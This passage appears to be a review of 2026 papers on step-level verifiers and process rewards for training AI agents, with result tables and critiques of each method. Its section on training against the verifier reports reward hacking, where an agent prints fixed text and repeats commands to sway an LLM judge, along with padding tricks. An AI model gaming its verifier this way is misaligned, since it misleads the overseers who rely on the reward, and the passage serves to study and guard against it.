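Outcome rewards alone would score the first two runs equally. The run with the invented sentence fails one of two checks at each step, so the process reward lowers its score. However, the run that missed the paragraph passes every check, because its mistake was in the search that the verifier skipped. A rule requiring two arms makes the one-item list fail one of its three checks. The rule would not help if the agent found only two arms of a three-arm trial.

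Without the two-arm rule, the run with the wrong answer "no placebo" gets a higher reward than the run with the invented sentence whenever the random weight w is below one third. This happens for about a third of the groups after the first 50 updates.

Xu and colleagues tested combinations of rewards on HotpotQA with a 4-billion-parameter model. "Annotated evidence" means that the process reward compared the agent's evidence with the supporting sentences that the dataset's annotators marked.

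| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no training) | 46.8% |
| Annotated evidence only | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome and a language-model judge | 58.3% |
| Outcome and program checks | 60.2% |
| Outcome and annotated evidence | 61.4% |

Rewarding good evidence alone barely improved the answers. Adding program checks to the outcome reward achieved two-thirds of the gain from annotated evidence, without annotations. The checks also added 2.5 points under a second training algorithm and 3.5 points with a 9-billion-parameter model. The paper lists a single random seed, so it is unclear how much these gains would vary between training runs.

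On mathematics problems with images, the language-model judge did slightly better than the program checks (35.2% against 34.5%). The program confirms that the agent cropped the image as recorded and that its answer matches its stated claim, but it doesn't interpret the picture. Each new domain also needs its own extractor and checks, and the agent has to attach citations to its actions for the program to check.

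### Workflow stages in a formal language

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, October 2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to reward agents that write software and use a terminal. This is not the team that divided deep-research runs into spans. Their system works in five steps.

1. The agent explores the task and writes a plan in stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix.
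2. A language model translates the plan into Lean and gives each stage conditions that must hold before and after it.
3. Once the agent has carried out the plan, a language model assigns each of its steps to a stage. The model sees the formal plan, the step and the steps on either side.
4. Programs check the conditions they can decide, and a language model judges the others.
5. The system combines these results to determine whether each stage met its closing condition.

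Step boundaries therefore come from the agent's plan rather than from line breaks. The system gives three separate rewards: α for the outcome (1 or −1), β for the stage (1 or −1) and γ for each tool call (0 or −1). Without a tool-call penalty, a step's reward is

r = α + 0.5β if the run succeeded
r = α + 0.2β if it failed

A step in a successful run gets 1.5 if its stage met the condition and 0.5 if it didn't. In a failed run, the values are −0.8 and −1.2. A penalised tool call gets −1, or keeps its −1.2 if it already had that value. The system uses these combined rewards only if none of the attempts at a task succeeded or at least 75% did. Otherwise it uses α alone, because the outcomes already separate good attempts from bad ones.

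The use of Lean may suggest that the system proves the agent's work correct, but the guarantee is much narrower. Suppose the stage that lists the trial arms has this closing condition:

quotes_match ∧ list_complete

A program can compare the quotations with the paper, but a language model has to judge whether the list is complete. If both results are "true", the whole condition follows logically, but the list may still be missing an arm if the model judged wrongly. If the translation left out list_complete, the quotation check alone would decide whether the stage passes. Lean can also check that the plan is internally consistent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not cover the translation, the assignment of steps to stages or the model's judgements.

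The team had Claude Fable 5.1 review 1,200 runs to estimate how often those parts go wrong. It found errors in 8.0% of the translated conditions, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 4.8% of the stage rewards. They checked 180 of its verdicts and disagreed with one. The runs averaged about five stages, so if errors are independent, about 22% of runs contain at least one wrong stage reward. Stage rewards were most often wrong because the judge received text in chunks of 16,384 tokens and so sometimes received only part of a stage.

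| Model | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 44.0% → 64.2% | 16.1% → 29.5% |
| 27 billion parameters | 83.0% → 84.2% | 69.6% → 77.3% |

These gains include the effect of ordinary outcome rewards, so they overstate what the stage and tool-call rewards contributed. An experiment with the smaller model is more informative. With outcome rewards alone, the model's score on software tasks rose for 15 training steps and was back near its starting level by step 20. With all three rewards, it kept improving and reached 56.0% after 30 steps. But the comparison was short, and one outcome-only run may have collapsed for other reasons. Training the final models took 64 high-end GPUs for 160 and 240 hours, and the system must also call a large language model to translate and judge the plans.

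### Comparing whole runs

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, published in July, avoid the problem of defining a step by judging whole runs. An existing language model, with no further training, reads the task, one criterion and two complete runs, and scores each run from 1 to 20. A conventional judge keeps only the most likely score. Their method uses the probability p(g) that the model gives to every score g:

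score = Σ g · p(g), for g = 1 to 20

If the model gives 15 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, the score is 15.4. The method averages eight readings under each of three criteria. For coding, these are whether the run meets all the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether its logs contain signs of failure. After rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, it converts the difference between two runs into a probability that one is better:

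P(i better than j) = 1/(1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

With many candidate runs, the method first compares each run with two others and then with a few leaders. For 20 runs and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

The graded scores help mainly by breaking ties. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. Both runs produced a faster query, but the agent compared the results on the original database in only one of them. Out of 100 readings, a judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct run 12 times and called a tie 88 times. The graded method, with 20 levels, preferred the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. If the judge had broken its ties at random, it would have been right about 56 times, which reduces the graded method's advantage from 65 readings to about 21.

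| Benchmark | Runs per task | Average run | Chosen run | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5, by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3, by different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the method solved about three more than an average run. It achieved 38% of the possible gain there and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored only 1.4 points higher than the strongest of the three models, which scored 76.8% alone. On MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

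The method needs 240 calls per task to compare every pair among five runs on three criteria, with eight readings per criterion, and each call has two full runs in its prompt. A developer can't tell from the result which step to repair.

Kwok and colleagues suggest using scores of unfinished runs to monitor an agent's progress. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. The score therefore rises almost as steadily in runs that fail, which limits its use for detecting them. The correlation also can't establish that the score is a calibrated estimate of progress, as Kwok and colleagues call it, because a counter that added one at every step would have a correlation of 1.

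### Longer runs, new domains and outside tests

All four papers describe their methods as general in some respect. In a strong test of that generality, evaluators from outside the team would apply the method to longer runs than those it was developed on, in a domain the developers hadn't prepared for.

The evidence on run length is the weakest. Xu and colleagues trained and tested only on runs of three to five steps, which they list as a limitation. Wang and colleagues argue that assigning steps to stages can scale to very long runs because each decision uses only neighbouring steps, but this doesn't show that the decisions stay accurate as runs get longer. The main results for DataPRM and for Kwok and colleagues' method aren't broken down by run length.

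Most of the evidence on how well verifiers carry over to new domains comes from new benchmarks in a familiar domain. The researchers who built DataPRM tested it only on data analysis, and left out the ScienceAgentBench tasks that involved training models. Xu and colleagues covered four domains, but they trained a separate agent and wrote separate checks for each, so only their interface carried over. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same two kinds of task, but they show that the training works for other agents, including a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters, which improved from 67.3% to 72.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

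Kwok and colleagues have the best evidence on new domains, since they used the same scoring method for code, health records and robot videos without training it for any of them, although someone still has to write criteria for each domain. Its accuracy at picking the video in which a robot made more progress was 87.4%, compared with 81.4% for the best reward model trained on robot data.

In all four papers, the people who built the method also chose the benchmarks and baselines and produced the results. This matters because good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. On DABStep, the DataPRM team found that a 72-billion-parameter PRM built by others did worse than a majority vote. That PRM was built for mathematics, so the result doesn't contradict its developers' own tests, but nobody could have predicted it from a good score on ProcessBench.

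### Training an agent against its verifier

An agent can learn to satisfy a verifier without getting better at the task. Wang and colleagues measured this by repeating their 30-step experiment without the tool-call penalties. The agent learned to print fixed text and repeat commands that only read files in order to influence the language model that judged its stages. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. It scored 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 56.0% of the agent trained with the penalties but above the untrained model's 44.0%, so it had still learned something useful from the exploited reward.

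They penalise such behaviour directly. A program looks for patterns such as the same command three times in a row, commands that do nothing, and scripts that only print fixed text. These rules never give a positive reward, so the agent can't earn anything from them. With the penalties, the team found almost no such behaviour, but they looked for it with the same patterns, so they would have missed any new trick. The higher benchmark score is better evidence that the penalties helped.

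Even without training, a search can exploit a verifier's mistakes. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the verifier, accuracy on DABStep fell from 29.6% to 24.0% as the number of runs rose from four to 16. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct run, but it also gives the verifier more chances to overrate a wrong one. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* argues that DataPRM resists such exploitation, based on a beam search, which repeatedly extends the partial runs with the highest scores. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 38.0% and then 38.9% as the search grew. This is a mild test, since the agent never adapted to the verifier.

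The same paper also used DataPRM's scores to train a 7-billion-parameter agent, which reached 78.7% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.8% on another, both higher than with outcome rewards alone. These accuracies are more convincing evidence of improvement than the steady rise in training reward, because half of the reward came from the verifier.

One safeguard is to ensure that a failed run can never receive a higher reward than a successful one. In DataPRM's training, half the reward is the outcome and half is the average step score. If the last step's score disagrees with the outcome, the system replaces that score with the outcome. In a run of T steps, a success therefore receives at least 0.5 + 0.5/T, and a failure at most 0.5 − 0.5/T. For ten steps, those limits are 0.55 and 0.45.

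Xu and colleagues' random weight gives no such protection, as the placebo example shows. An agent can't persuade a fixed program to give a wrong verdict, but it may still find ways to raise its score. For instance, if every equation in a mathematical solution has equal weight, the agent can add trivial ones such as 1 + 1 = 2, much as harmless extra steps can raise a mean score. Xu and colleagues don't report looking for this behaviour.

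Kwok and colleagues added their verifier's scores to the training reward for a robot and for a model that solves mathematics problems. Without the scores, the robot needed about 1.8 times as many training steps to reach the same success rate, and the mathematics model needed about 1.1 times as many. Neither was a language model making a long series of tool calls, where the agent has more room to take actions that only look useful.

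Outcome rewards protect against these problems only if some attempts at a task succeed and others fail. When every attempt fails, they all get the same outcome reward, so the verifier's scores alone determine which attempt the agent learns to imitate. Wang and colleagues use their stage rewards for exactly these groups of failed attempts. Both Xu and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues present learning from such groups as an advantage, since the agent learns nothing from them with outcome rewards alone. But these groups contain no successful run that could correct the verifier. If four attempts at the drowning question all miss the dog bite paragraph, artefact checks will give the highest score to the one with the most reliable quotations, even if another came closer to finding the paragraph.
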